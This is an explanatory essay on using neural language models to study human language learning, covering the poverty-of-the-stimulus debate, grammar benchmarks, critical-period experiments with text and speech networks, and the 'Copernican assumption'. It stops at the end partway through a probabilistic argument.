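# Language Models as Models of Human Language Learners, and the Copernican Assumption

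## How children and language models learn language

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict missing or upcoming words in text. Over the past decade, linguists, psychologists and computer scientists have trained such networks to study how people learn language. Researchers can delete every relative clause from a network's training text to test whether it still learns the rest of English grammar, an experiment they could not ethically run on a child. It is harder to draw conclusions about children from the results. One justification for doing so is the Copernican assumption, which holds that humans and language models are ordinary members of the class of language learners and should be presumed to share learning properties unless there is reason to think otherwise.

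### What children achieve, and from what

Children reliably acquire their native language by about age five (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026, *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*). English-speaking children typically produce their first words between nine and fifteen months and begin to combine words between eighteen and twenty-four months. Sometime between the ages of three and four, nearly everything they say becomes grammatical. Dąbrowska (2015) quotes this timetable in *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* mainly to complain that it hides how much children vary. One normally developing child may understand ten times as many words as another of the same age, and some children combine words at fourteen months while others don't start until after their second birthday.

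Estimates of how much speech children hear along the way also vary. Dąbrowska arrives at 42 million words between the ages of one and five, assuming eight hours of exposure a day at 3,600 words an hour. The estimates that Yang and colleagues collect run from 6 million to 60 million words by age five. Much of this speech is simple. In the North American part of CHILDES, an archive of transcribed talk with children, sentences average 5 words, against 25 in Wikipedia, according to Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023), in *How poor is the stimulus?*

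Some of the speech children hear is not addressed to them. *Children Learn Best From Their Peers* reports that among the Shipibo-Konibo of Peru, children heard about 4 minutes of speech directed to them per hour, nearly half of it from other children, and about 16 minutes of speech directed to others. Foushee and Srinivasan (2024), in *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, found that Tseltal infants in Mexico, whom adults seldom address, still knew common nouns, as well as greetings they could only have overheard. Parents also do not reliably correct children's grammatical mistakes, though they often ask what the child meant or rephrase what the child said. Children therefore hear many examples of speech but get little explicit instruction about what people don't say.

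### Learning by predicting the next word

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, then revises that list several times. At each revision, the attention mechanism mixes in information from other tokens in the context, giving some more influence than others. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, use the word "it" as an example. Attention lets the network draw on whichever earlier word "it" refers to in a given sentence. The lists and their revisions depend on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers that start out random.

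Take a sentence from Linzen and Baroni (2020), in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*: "the children went outside to play". The network receives the first five words and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose, with invented numbers and a vocabulary of only four words, that it gives "table" 0.4, "eat" 0.3, "sleep" 0.2 and "play" 0.1. The text continues with "play". The error is the surprisal of that word, the negative logarithm of its probability:

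−log₂(0.1) ≈ 3.3 bits

Had "play" received a probability of 1, the error would have been zero.

The training program then works backwards through the network, calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error, and moves each weight slightly in that direction. The network computes each word's probability from a score, and that score should change in proportion to the outcome (1 for "play", 0 for the rest) minus the probability. The difference is +0.9 for "play" and −0.4, −0.3 and −0.2 for "table", "eat" and "sleep". If the scores change by half those amounts, the probability of "play" rises to 0.17 and its surprisal falls to about 2.6 bits. In real training, the steps are far smaller and change the weights that produce the scores, not the scores directly. The network uses the same weights for every sentence, so an adjustment that helps with "play" here also changes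 its predictions about sentences it was not trained on.

This procedure is defined without reference to nouns, subjects or clauses. Linzen and Baroni point out that a standard network acquires whatever grammar it has from exposure to text and from general features of its design, which do not include a preference for rules based on phrase structure.

### One set of questions, two rules

That missing preference matters because examples never settle by themselves what a learner should conclude from them. Consider how English forms yes/no questions. "The boy will win" corresponds to "Will the boy win?" A learner who hears many such pairs could adopt either of two rules:

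- First-auxiliary rule: move the first auxiliary (a helping verb such as "will", "can" or "has") to the front.
- Main-auxiliary rule: move the auxiliary of the main clause to the front.

The two rules give the same result for short sentences but different results when the subject contains a clause of its own. Yedetore and colleagues give the example "The boy who has talked can read". The main-auxiliary rule turns this into "Can the boy who has talked read?", while the first-auxiliary rule produces "Has the boy who talked can read?", which English speakers reject.

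A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour one of these rules when its data fit both equally well. Every learner has one. To identify a network's bias, researchers train it on sentences that leave the choice between the rules almost entirely open, then test it on sentences that force a choice.

Yedetore and colleagues trained two kinds of network on about 9 million words that adults had said around children. One kind was the transformer, and the other was the LSTM, an older design that reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary. For each test sentence, they compared the probabilities the networks gave to six candidate questions. Only one of the six ranked first less often than the correct question, and more than 70% of the time the top-ranked question relied at least partly on the linear order of the words. In a further experiment, the networks learned to turn statements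 into questions. They almost always chose the right first word for ordinary questions from the transcripts, but on sentences where the two rules give different questions, they followed the first-auxiliary rule more often than the main-auxiliary rule. For some pairs of auxiliaries, they favoured one word wherever it stood. Success would have been harder to interpret than this failure, because a network that always moved the *last* auxiliary would also have passed the six-way test.

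### The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument

Children do better, and linguists since Noam Chomsky in the 1960s have built an argument on that fact. Yang and colleagues set it out in five steps, which for yes/no questions come to this:

1. A child learning English has to find the right rule for questions among several that fit most of what she hears.
2. Sentences that would rule out the wrong rules are very rare in her input.
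3. Children nevertheless settle on the main-auxiliary rule.
4. It is not obvious how a learner with only general-purpose abilities could pick out that rule from such evidence.
5. Children must therefore bring to the task some bias that is specific to language.

Nativists and empiricists agree that something about human biology makes language possible, since rabbits exposed to English never learn it. Nativists hold that language learning requires innate knowledge specific to language. Empiricists hold that general abilities, such as tracking which words occur together and working out what speakers intend, are enough.

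Step 3 has decent support. Crain and Nakayama found in 1987 that children between three and five made many errors with these questions, but most of the errors, such as repeating the main auxiliary ("Did the dog who has seen a boy did try?"), respected phrase structure. Later work also found occasional first-auxiliary errors.

Step 2 is more contentious. Yang and colleagues cite an estimate that the deciding sentences make up less than 0.1% of speech to children, and their own count gives 0.22%. Dąbrowska cites an estimate by Pullum and Scholz that by age three, most children have heard between 7,500 and 22,000 utterances that contradict the first-auxiliary rule. These figures are fairly close, since 42 million words, at five words a sentence, make roughly 8 million sentences, and 0.1% of those is about 8,000. Much of the disagreement is about how many examples a learner needs. Some nativists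 add that a child can't learn that an incorrect question is forbidden just from hearing the correct one. Empiricists answer that a learner who keeps track of probabilities can notice that a form never appears where she would expect it.

Dąbrowska's own objection is to step 1. In the constructionist account she favours, children do not derive questions from statements, so they never have to choose which auxiliary to move. She follows a girl called Naomi, who at one year and eleven months asked "can I get down?" and for weeks used "can" questions only to ask permission for herself. Naomi asked "Can you draw eyes?" about seven weeks after her first "can" question. Her fixed phrases gradually became frames with slots that other words could fill. This account is plausible for short questions. It extends to "Can the boy who has talked read?" only if the child treats "the boy who has talked" as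 a single unit that fits a slot, which constructionists think she learns to do without innate grammar.

Language models bear most directly on step 4, because they have no built-in grammar and researchers can control their input. The networks of Yedetore and colleagues seem to support the nativist, but they had only words to learn from, without intonation, sight or anyone to talk to. Yang and colleagues have since found, however, that models trained on 10 million words score above chance on several disputed constructions.

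### Testing grammar with minimal pairs

A network cannot report whether a sentence sounds right, so researchers compare probabilities. A minimal pair consists of two sentences that differ in one grammatical point. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, give this one:

- The cats annoy Tim.
- The cats annoys Tim.

The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim" both begin with "The cats", so that part cancels out when they are compared. Suppose a model gives "annoy" a probability of 0.002 after "The cats" and gives "annoys" 0.0001. It then gives "Tim" 0.001 after "annoy" and 0.0012 after "annoys". The products are 0.000002 for the grammatical sentence and 0.00000012 for the ungrammatical one. The grammatical sentence is about 17 times more probable, so the model passes,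 and the size of the margin does not affect its score.

BLiMP contains 67,000 such pairs in English, 1,000 for each of 67 contrasts, which are grouped into 12 grammatical phenomena. Guessing would score 50%. Individual volunteers agreed with the intended answer 88.6% of the time, and a majority vote among them agreed 96.4% of the time. The best model in the original tests, OpenAI's GPT-2, scored 81.5%. A model that only counts sequences of up to five words scored 61.2%, so quite shallow statistics are enough to get some of the pairs right.

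The sentences were generated from templates, so the pairs are well matched but odd. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes their low structural diversity and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues had already acknowledged that some sentences were strange ("Sam ran around some glaciers"), but argued that both sentences in a pair are equally strange, so the difference in probability still reflects the grammar. This is a fair defence of each comparison, but it does not show that a high score reflects broad grammatical knowledge. The twelve categories also leave out the formation of yes/no questions.

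### What a model can be used for

Even a perfect score would not show how the network achieved it. Cognitive scientists usually explain this using three levels of analysis, which the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to both minds and networks. The computational level concerns what problem a system solves and what the ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedures the system uses to approximate that solution. The implementation level concerns how a physical system, such as a brain, carries out those procedures. A child and a transformer that both produced the right question every time would match at the computational level, but they would differ at the algorithmic level if one analysed the sentence into phrases and the other added up thousands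 of small statistical cues.

How much such a difference matters depends on what the researcher wants from the model. The least demanding use is to prove that something is learnable. Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, recommend ablation, which means removing a supposed advantage, such as an innate preference for phrase structure, and testing whether the model still learns. If it does, and it had no other substantial advantage over a child, then children probably don't need that advantage either. They may still have it, because it helps to be born with useful knowledge rather than have to acquire it. This argument doesn't require the network to work as a child does, but it only shows what can be learned under the model's training conditions. Millière and Buckner distinguish the claim that no amount of text could teach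 grammar from the claim that a child's actual input could not. Large models are strong evidence against the first claim, but they don't refute the second because they train on far more text than any child hears.

Researchers also compare models with humans by giving both the same sentences and looking for shared patterns of success and failure. This requires a rule for translating the model's output into something measurable in people, which Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) call a linking hypothesis in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*. A common one is that words with higher surprisal take people longer to read. A model may fit human data closely under one linking hypothesis but not under another.

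The most ambitious use treats the model as a theory of how people learn or process language, which holds that they use the same kind of procedure as the network. That is a claim about Marr's algorithmic level, and matching behaviour supports it only weakly. Shah and colleagues think a single model that behaves like people offers at most a "proof of possibility", and they want researchers to vary designs and training until it is clear which features the match depends on. In *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025) suggest a more modest use of the network as a proxy for a theory that also assumes little innate grammar but differs from the network in other important ways. They think current models give only limited help even with that.

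A transformer trained on everything one family said to its daughter might choose the wrong auxiliary verb. The daughter heard the same words, but she could also see her surroundings, her parents responded to her, and no engineer designed her brain. Drawing a conclusion about her from the network's mistake therefore needs a justification.

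## The critical-period experiment that prompted the assumption

Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) proposed the Copernican assumption towards the end of *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*. Adults who take up a second language rarely master it as fully as children do. The researchers tested whether language models have the same trouble, hoping to learn why people have it.

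### How age affects language learning

Suppose a woman and her five-year-old daughter move from Finland to England and stop speaking Finnish. The daughter will probably learn to speak English like a native, but her mother probably won't. The daughter may also forget her Finnish, while her mother keeps most of hers for life. People learn a second language less well if they start after childhood, and they lose little of their first language if they stop using it after childhood. Researchers call these two patterns critical period effects.

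Constantinescu and colleagues cite a 2003 study of Korean-born adoptees in France who no longer recognised Korean at all, although some had lived in Korea for up to eight years.

It is harder to establish when learning ability declines, because people's eventual level depends on how long they have been learning as well as on how fast they learn. In 2018, Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker, in *A critical period for second language acquisition*, tried to separate the two using an online grammar quiz, with data from 669,498 people. Imagine that learning ability dropped at 15 and that mastering a language took ten years. Someone who started at six would end up slightly below native level, even though her ability at six was as good as anyone's. The researchers therefore modelled grammatical proficiency at age t as

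g(t) = 1 − exp(−∫ E·r dt)

The integral runs from the age at which a person first met English to her current age. r is her learning rate at each age, and E adjusts for how much English she gets. Proficiency rises quickly at first and then levels off. In the version that fit best, r stayed constant until 17.4 years and then fell steadily. This version explained 89% of the variation in performance, against 66% for one in which r never changed. Learners still had to start by the age of 10 to 12 to reach native level, because later starters had too little time before r began to fall.

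The cut-off at age 17.4 is disputed. *Critical Period Claim Revisited* (van der Slik, Schepens and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed the same data and found that a continuous decline fit better for monolinguals, bilinguals and people immersed in English from early on. But data from another 466,607 people again showed a sharp decline at the end of adolescence. Nobody seriously disputes that people who start young and stay immersed tend to do better in the long run, but *The Critical Period Hypothesis in Second Language Acquisition* warns against treating that advantage as proof of a critical period.

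There is also evidence of a critical period for first languages, much of it from deaf people who first encountered a sign language late. Constantinescu and colleagues left this out because simulating it would have meant first training a network on something other than language. Mayberry and Kluender (2017), in *Rethinking the critical period*, argue that starting a first language late has largely different effects from starting a second language late, so findings about one may not apply to the other.

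### Maturation or experience

Most explanations start from a loss of plasticity, meaning that the brain's language areas change less readily as people get older. Innate accounts attribute this loss to human development. In one version, children have a specialised capacity for acquiring grammar, often called Universal Grammar, and adults have lost some or all of it. Others are not specific to language. In late childhood and adolescence, for example, the brain removes many unused connections between neurons, including some that might have been used for a second language.

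Experiential accounts attribute the loss to learning itself. As a learner gets better at one language, the connections that support it become harder to change, which researchers call entrenchment. The psychologists Andrew Ellis and Matthew Lambon Ralph explained in 2000 how this could happen in the small neural networks of the time. In a standard network, each unit has an output a between 0 and 1, and training scales changes to the unit's weights by a(1 − a). A unit in a fresh network has an output of around 0.5, which makes this factor about 0.25. After long training, the output may be 0.98 and the factor about 0.02, so the same error changes the weights about one-thirteenth as much. The network has become hard to correct because it learned its first task well, which Seidenberg and Zevin called the "paradox of success".

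Many researchers think that both kinds of cause contribute, and some add social ones, such as adults being less willing to experiment or less eager to fit in. Constantinescu and colleagues concentrated on two extreme claims that a network could refute:

- Strong innate claim: nothing can account for critical period effects without innate limits on learning.
- Strong experiential claim: any learner that succeeds by picking up statistical patterns must end up showing the effects.

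The strong innate and strong experiential claims are both about what is necessary, so one counterexample is enough to refute either. A general-purpose learner that showed critical-period effects without built-in maturation would refute the strong innate claim. The researchers considered transformers general enough for this test because, although they have some biases, they also work well on images and protein structures. A network that learned its first language successfully and did not show the effects would refute the strong experiential claim. It would not prove the strong innate claim, because another learner, possibly a human, might still develop the effects from experience alone.

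### Training networks on two languages

The researchers trained two transformers from scratch on English paired with either German, a close relative, or Finnish, which is unrelated. GPT-2, with 137 million weights, learned to predict the next token, and RoBERTa, with 125 million, learned to fill in hidden tokens. Each language supplied 600 million tokens from subtitles, books and Wikipedia. The English text came to about 408 million words, roughly ten times Dąbrowska's estimate for a young child, and the networks made six passes, or epochs, through it.

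The networks differed in when they met each language:

| Condition | Training | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Monolingual | One dataset, then another of the same size in the same language | Speaker of one language |
| Interleaved | Both languages in alternation from the start | Bilingual from birth |
| Sequential | First language, then only the second | Emigrant who stops using her first language |
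| Sequential-interleaved | First language, then both in alternation | Late learner who keeps using her first language |
| Sequential-EWC | As in sequential, with a penalty for changing weights that matter to the first language | Late learner whose brain has become less plastic |

All the networks except the monolingual and sequential-interleaved ones had the same total exposure to each language. The researchers tested grammar with BLiMP and also measured perplexity, which is lower the better a network predicts a text. They then gave the networks some extra training and tested them on GLUE, which covers tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. BLiMP and GLUE were in English only, so the researchers made English the second language when they studied second-language learning and the first when they studied forgetting.

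### Late starts did no harm, but the first language disappeared

The interleaved networks, which were trained on English from the start, ended up slightly worse at it than the sequential networks, which began English only after six epochs of German or Finnish. If networks resembled people, the interleaved ones would have done better. The gap was wider for RoBERTa than for GPT-2. The monolingual networks did best of all, which Constantinescu and colleagues count as a further difference from humans, on the grounds that early bilinguals resemble monolinguals. But Hartshorne and colleagues found that even people who grew up with English and another language scored slightly below monolinguals, so this difference is smaller than it sounds.

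The comparison is also complicated because, by the end of training, the sequential networks had largely lost their German or Finnish and could use all their weights for English, while the interleaved networks had to maintain two languages. A late learner who keeps her first language is closer to the sequential-interleaved condition. In that condition, continuing the first language rather than dropping it made English worse in GPT-2 but better in RoBERTa.

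The forgetting was much clearer. When the networks learned English first and then stopped receiving it, they quickly forgot almost all of it. Their GLUE scores fell less than their BLiMP scores, probably because the extra training for GLUE let them relearn some English. Networks that continued to receive English alongside the new language kept all their English. Adults who emigrate don't seem to need continued exposure to keep their first language, although the researchers note that they may still talk to themselves in it.

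Neither result was a complete surprise. Engineers had long known that training a network on one task often helps it learn a related one, and that the network then tends to forget the first task, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The new finding was that, given the same amount of input, networks learned a second language at least as well when they learned the two languages one after the other as when they learned both together.

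Critical period effects in people grow stronger with age, so six epochs might have been too few to show them. The researchers repeated the experiment with 48 epochs per language, though with only one run per condition. The interleaved and sequential networks were then about equally good at English, but the sequential ones still lost much of their first language, so eight times as much training had not entrenched it.

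A final experiment varied the first language. GPT-2 learned from 100 million tokens of one of ten natural languages, ranging from Dutch to Korean, or of the programming language Java, and then from 100 million tokens of English. First languages more distant from English led to slightly worse English perplexity, but the BLiMP scores followed no clear pattern. Starting with Java helped English grammar more than starting with most of the human languages did. These differences are small and irregular and may be partly random, and they give no sign that a particular kind of first language interferes with learning a second.

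### Building a critical period in

Constantinescu and colleagues then reduced the networks' plasticity deliberately, using a technique called elastic weight consolidation (EWC). Engineers developed it to limit catastrophic forgetting. Once the network has finished its first language, training continues with a modified loss:

total loss = second-language loss + λ × penalty

Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026), in *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, who adapted the code but did not vary when the second language began, write out the penalty as

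Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of a weight at the end of first-language training and θᵢ is its current value. Fᵢ, the weight's Fisher information, measures how much the network's first-language predictions would change if that weight moved. If two weights each move by 0.5, and one has an F of 2 and the other an F of 0.01 (invented numbers), they add 0.5 and 0.0025 to the penalty. With λ at 20, the value the researchers used for GPT-2, they raise the total loss by 10 and 0.05. Training therefore leaves the first weight almost where it was and adapts the second to the new language.

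Networks trained this way kept much of their first language and learned the second much less well, so both human effects appeared together. At high values of λ, the networks kept the first language intact but learned almost nothing of the second, and at low values they learned the second but forgot the first. Keeping the first language at monolingual level worsened performance in the second by about 1.5 nats, meaning the network gave the correct token about 4.5 times less probability on average. The researchers chose the λ at which the networks ended up about equally good at both languages. The second language did not catch up even in the longer run of 48 epochs, so the penalty limited how much the network could learn as well as how fast.

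The networks' retention of their first language is not much evidence about people, because engineers designed EWC to preserve earlier learning. Their poorer learning of the second language is more informative, since it shows that a single loss of plasticity can produce both effects. But the impairment looks more severe than in people. In the data of Hartshorne and colleagues, immersed learners who began English in their late twenties eventually outscored native speakers aged about seven, and such learners don't usually forget their first language as a result. Plasticity in the networks also dropped in a single step, whereas human learning ability seems to decline over years. Constantinescu and colleagues accept that they can't say how closely the size of the effect matches humans, and they don't claim that the brain uses anything like EWC.

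### Whether the networks were a fair test

Constantinescu and colleagues conclude that the results from their ordinary networks refute the strong experiential claim and only weakly support the strong innate one. The experiential claim is about successful learners, so the refutation depends on the networks having learned their first language successfully. The GPT-2 models in the sequential and interleaved conditions scored about 75% on BLiMP, compared with 89% for people. A defender of entrenchment could argue that these networks never learned any language well enough to become entrenched in it. The researchers doubt that better transformers would behave differently, and the 48-epoch run gives that view some support, but they did not test better transformers.

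The learning rate is a more serious problem. It sets how far each training step moves the weights, and engineers normally reduce it during training to get better results. In this experiment it shrank during the first language and went back up when the second began. The researchers followed standard practice, but they concede that the restart may have given the networks artificial plasticity just when a critical period should have appeared. If the steps had stayed small, the networks might have kept their German and learned English badly. Even that would not have confirmed entrenchment, because the loss of plasticity would have come from a schedule the researchers fixed in advance, much as it would from a maturational timetable.

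The networks also learned from text alone. A person's two languages refer to the same world, so someone who has stopped speaking Finnish still sees the objects and people she used to talk about in Finnish, which might help her retain the language. It is less obvious why this shared experience would make English harder for her to learn. So adding images or sound might make the networks' forgetting more like a person's without producing the difficulty with second languages.

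It is unclear why the small networks of the 1980s and 1990s showed entrenchment and GPT-2 and RoBERTa did not. Constantinescu and colleagues suggest that modern networks have so much spare capacity that they can learn one language thoroughly without becoming fixed in it. The activation function may also matter. In GPT-2 and RoBERTa, its output does not level off at high values, which weakens the mechanism that Ellis and Lambon Ralph described.

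### A network with a critical period for vision

Early experience can do lasting harm to some modern networks. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained networks to classify small photographs, which they blurred for the first part of training to imitate the vision of a child born with cataracts. They then trained every network on sharp images for another 160 epochs. Networks whose images stayed blurred beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs never fully recovered, and their final error rate was up to three times as high as normal. Forty epochs of blur did the most damage when they began around epoch 30, and little or none when they began much later.

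A shrinking learning rate could not explain this, because the effect also appeared when the researchers kept the rate constant. They traced it to the network's Fisher information, which rose steeply early in training and then fell. If a network was first trained on sharp images after this decline, it could no longer redistribute its processing among its layers.

The strong innate claim rules out such a result in language, but this one was in vision. It shows that a learner can have a critical period without biological maturation, so the existence of one in humans doesn't prove that maturation causes it. It doesn't show that a second language would suffer. When Achille and colleagues turned the images upside down instead of blurring them, the networks recovered completely once the images were the right way up. Blurring removes fine detail that the rest of the network needs to build on, whereas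 an upside-down photograph keeps all its edges and textures. Switching from German to English text may be more like turning the photographs over, since much of what a network learns from one language remains useful for the other. That would explain why Constantinescu and colleagues found no harm from a late start, but nobody has tested the comparison directly.

### Starting with a small memory

Another explanation for children's success is that their minds are limited. Under the "less is more" hypothesis, which Elissa Newport proposed in 1990, a child who can hold only a few words in memory picks up basic patterns from short stretches of speech, while an adult takes in more and gets distracted by its complexity. This is a maturational account, but it does not require innate knowledge of language.

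Mita, Yoshida and Oseki (2025), in *Developmentally-plausible Working Memory Shapes a Critical Period for Language Acquisition*, tested it on a small version of GPT-2 that learned from 5 million words of child-directed speech. They subtracted a penalty from the attention between two words in proportion to the distance between them, so at first the network relied mostly on nearby words. The penalty shrank with every epoch, so the network's memory grew.

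The network with the growing memory scored 62.2% on a test of minimal pairs built from children's vocabulary, against 56.5% for an ordinary network and 56.8% for one with a fixed memory limit. When the researchers reversed the schedule so that memory shrank during training, the network scored 56.5%. This control rules out the possibility that any change in memory would have helped. The advantage also appeared with Wikipedia text, where the growing memory scored 59.1% and the shrinking one 52.9%.

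All these scores are low, since guessing gives 50%, and accuracy varied widely between constructions. The growing memory raised accuracy on pronoun case from 70.8% to 95.2% but lowered it from 73.3% to 43.1% on ellipsis, where a speaker leaves out words that the listener can fill in. Every network scored at chance on subject–verb agreement. The results suggest that a small early memory helps with some constructions, but they do not show a general advantage for grammar. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) also found a benefit from limiting a transformer's memory, although the limit made the model worse at predicting people's reading times.

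Mita and colleagues describe their result as a critical period effect, but they studied only first-language learning and did not vary when it began. The ordinary network had an adult-sized memory from the start, so it roughly resembles a late learner, but unlike a real adult it had no first language. A direct test would compare a network that starts a second language after its memory has grown with one that starts earlier. Even a positive result would support maturation rather than entrenchment, because the growth of memory was programmed in advance.

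### Networks that learn from speech

An accent is one of the most familiar signs that someone learned a language late, but a network trained on text cannot have one. In *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) therefore repeated the test with HuBERT, which learns from recordings without transcripts. They trained networks on recordings of parents talking to young children in English, Japanese and French. Each network started a second language at one of ten points between 5,000 and 120,000 training steps, then trained for another 120,000 steps on that language, either alone or mixed with the first. The researchers then played each network three recordings, such as "dig", "dog" and another speaker's "dig", and checked whether it represented the second "dig" as closer to the first "dig" than to "dog".

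Later switches left second-language performance the same or improved it. The effect on the first language was also the opposite of what happens in humans. The longer a network had trained on its first language before a complete switch, the more of it the network lost, while networks that switched early improved in it. They may have improved because a network has learned very little after 5,000 steps, so it has little to forget, and practice with any speech could make it better at telling sounds apart. The lack of harm from a late start is harder to dismiss, and it matches the result for text. Koga and colleagues conclude that innate mechanisms are probably needed to explain the human effects, but their evidence shows only that this kind of learning does not produce the effects by itself.

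Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion by looking inside the network. They imitated international adoption by training speech recognisers on one language and then switching them abruptly to another, using English, French and German. They also addressed part of the difficulty in the text experiment by leaving out the usual late reduction in the learning rate. A network switched from German to French soon recognised German little better than if it had ignored the audio. Its French eventually matched that of a network trained only on French, at 93.6% against 93.7%.

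The German had nevertheless left traces, mainly in the lowest layers, which process sound before the network has sorted it into consonants and vowels. When the researchers retrained the "adopted" networks on German, they reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than networks never trained on it. They also needed 12.8% fewer steps than networks trained first on English, so the benefit did not come just from having learned two languages. Swapping their lowest layers with those of a network never trained on German removed much of the advantage.

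Human adoptees show something similar. Korean adoptees in Sweden and the Netherlands have relearned Korean sound contrasts unusually fast, although *Early development of abstract language knowledge* describes another study that found no such advantage among adoptees after about two years of Korean classes. Plantinga and colleagues show that ordinary learning can also leave such lasting traces, which researchers have often taken as a sign of a biologically timed window. Plantinga and colleagues attribute the traces to entrenchment, in which later learning comes to depend on the lowest layers and so makes them hard to change.

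This is a narrower kind of entrenchment than the strong experiential claim needs. The networks lost the use of their first language, and having learned it did not hold back the second. The network that switched from German to French needed 30% fewer training steps on French to reach 80% accuracy than a network that started with French. Evidence from people also counts against the idea that a retained first language blocks a second. *Irreversible specialization for speech perception in early international adoptees* reports that adoptees whose brains responded more strongly to the sounds of their birth language also responded more strongly to those of their adoptive language. If the first language blocked the second, a stronger response to the birth language should go with a weaker response to the adoptive one.

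The disagreement is partly about who bears the burden of proof. Plantinga and colleagues want the experiential account to be the default, so anyone who proposes a biological cause must show what it adds to ordinary learning. Constantinescu and colleagues, appealing to "a sort of Copernican Principle", presume that ordinary learning does not cause critical period effects in humans either. They ask anyone who disagrees to identify which difference between people and networks is responsible.

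## The Copernican assumption and what follows from it

Constantinescu and colleagues state the Copernican assumption in one paragraph about the limitations of their experiment. They consider transformers "inherently limited as models of human learners", but think the results should still change beliefs about people somewhat. They suppose that people and language models are both ordinary members of the theoretical class of language learners, and from this they infer something about how people learn.

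### The argument in steps

In full, the argument goes like this:

1. People and language models both belong to the class of possible language learners.
2. Neither is extraordinary within that class.
3. Unextraordinary members of a class share their properties, unless there is reason to think otherwise.
4. In language models, ordinary learning does not produce critical period effects.
5. By default, then, ordinary learning does not produce them in people.
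6. People nevertheless show the effects.
7. Something besides ordinary learning must therefore produce them in people, such as a biologically timed loss of plasticity.

The last step is close to what Constantinescu and colleagues write in their conclusion. They expect features that people don't share with models to need "idiosyncratic innate mechanisms" more often than shared features do.

This argument from similarity is odd because it begins with a difference. A Finnish woman who moves to England at 35 struggles with English, while a network switched from Finnish to English does not. The researchers assume that learning works the same way in both at a deeper level, and attribute the difference to something extra in her. Similarly, someone who assumes that two cars have the same engine will look for a heavy load in the one that climbs a hill more slowly. That makes sense if the engines are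 alike, but nobody has examined how learning works inside both the woman and the network.

If people and networks learn by the same mechanism, people are unusual in having a brake on it, and if they don't, at least one of them learns in an unusual way. Modesty about our place among learners therefore doesn't favour either option. The reason to favour the brake is that biologists already know that human brains mature and prune their connections, so nobody has to invent it to save the argument. But they don't know whether it is what makes English hard for the Finnish woman.

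The assumption puts the burden of proof on anyone who denies that the mechanism is shared. Suppose a psychologist thinks adults struggle with English because they already know Finnish so well. Both sides agree that adults struggle, so pointing that out isn't enough. Constantinescu and colleagues want her to explain what about people makes a second language harder to learn once they know a first, when this did not happen in GPT-2.

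### Typical stars and the Berlin Wall

In cosmology, the Copernican principle is that we do not occupy a privileged position in the universe. In *Privileged, Typical, or not even that?*, Beisbart (2006) distinguishes it from the cosmological principle, which is that the universe would look roughly the same from anywhere else. The cosmological principle is significantly stronger, and he thinks the usual inference to it from the Copernican principle is open to challenge.

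There is a similar gap between steps 2 and 3 of the argument about learners. Two people with ordinary blood groups often have different ones. How often two members of a class match depends on how varied the class is. If 90% of learners have some trait, two learners picked at random will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If only half have it, they will match half the time, so knowing whether one learner has the trait doesn't help predict whether the other does.

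Astronomers can check how varied their classes of objects are. *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time*, a 2019 paper, notes that there are well-defined criteria for judging whether the Sun is typical of our galaxy's main-sequence stars, which shine by fusing hydrogen in their cores. Nobody has a comparable census of language learners. Cosmologists also treat the Copernican principle as open to revision. Scientific American describes a proposal that would explain the observations attributed to dark energy without it, but would require our galaxy to be near the centre of the observable universe.

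The best-known attempt to derive numbers from the principle is a forecasting rule that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published in 1993. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) explains the reasoning. If you come across something at a random moment in its existence, there is a 95% chance that you are in the middle 95% of its lifetime. At the start of that period, one fortieth of the lifetime has passed and thirty-nine fortieths remain, and at the end the proportions are reversed. So, with 95% confidence, its remaining lifetime will be between 1/39 and 39 times its current age. When Gott saw the Berlin Wall in 1969, it was eight years old, so the rule predicted that it would stand for between about ten weeks and 312 more years. It fell twenty years later. Gott also applied the rule to the 313 heads of state and government in power on 27 May 1993. Of the 312 cases decided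 by 2003, the rule was right in 295, or 94.6%.

Critics accept that the rule is often right, but dispute the reason for trusting it in any particular case. Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*, imagines a terrorist who plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight and has the explosives in his truck. He would be foolish to estimate its future from its age. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that the Copernican principle has no bearing on the forecast once the age is known. If many walls with different lifespans are each visited at a random moment, half the visitors will arrive in the first half of their wall's life. But a visitor who knows that her wall is eight years old should consider only walls that lasted at least eight years. How many of those reach sixteen depends on how long walls tend to last, and the principle provides no information about that.

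Caves would apply the rule only to things with no identifiable timescale. Human lives have one, so the rule works badly for a 90-year-old, giving her an even chance of reaching 180. Gott calculates that the rule would still hold for 96% of everyone alive in 1993, but concedes that it does worse for the very young and very old. So the rule can be accurate across a population but a poor guide to someone whose age we know. People and GPT-2 are likewise particular learners that researchers know a great deal about.

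### How much one network should change a researcher's mind

The Copernican assumption becomes easier to judge when it is put as a probability. Let I be the claim that experience alone does not produce critical period effects in people. How much one network should change a researcher's confidence in I depends on two quantities:

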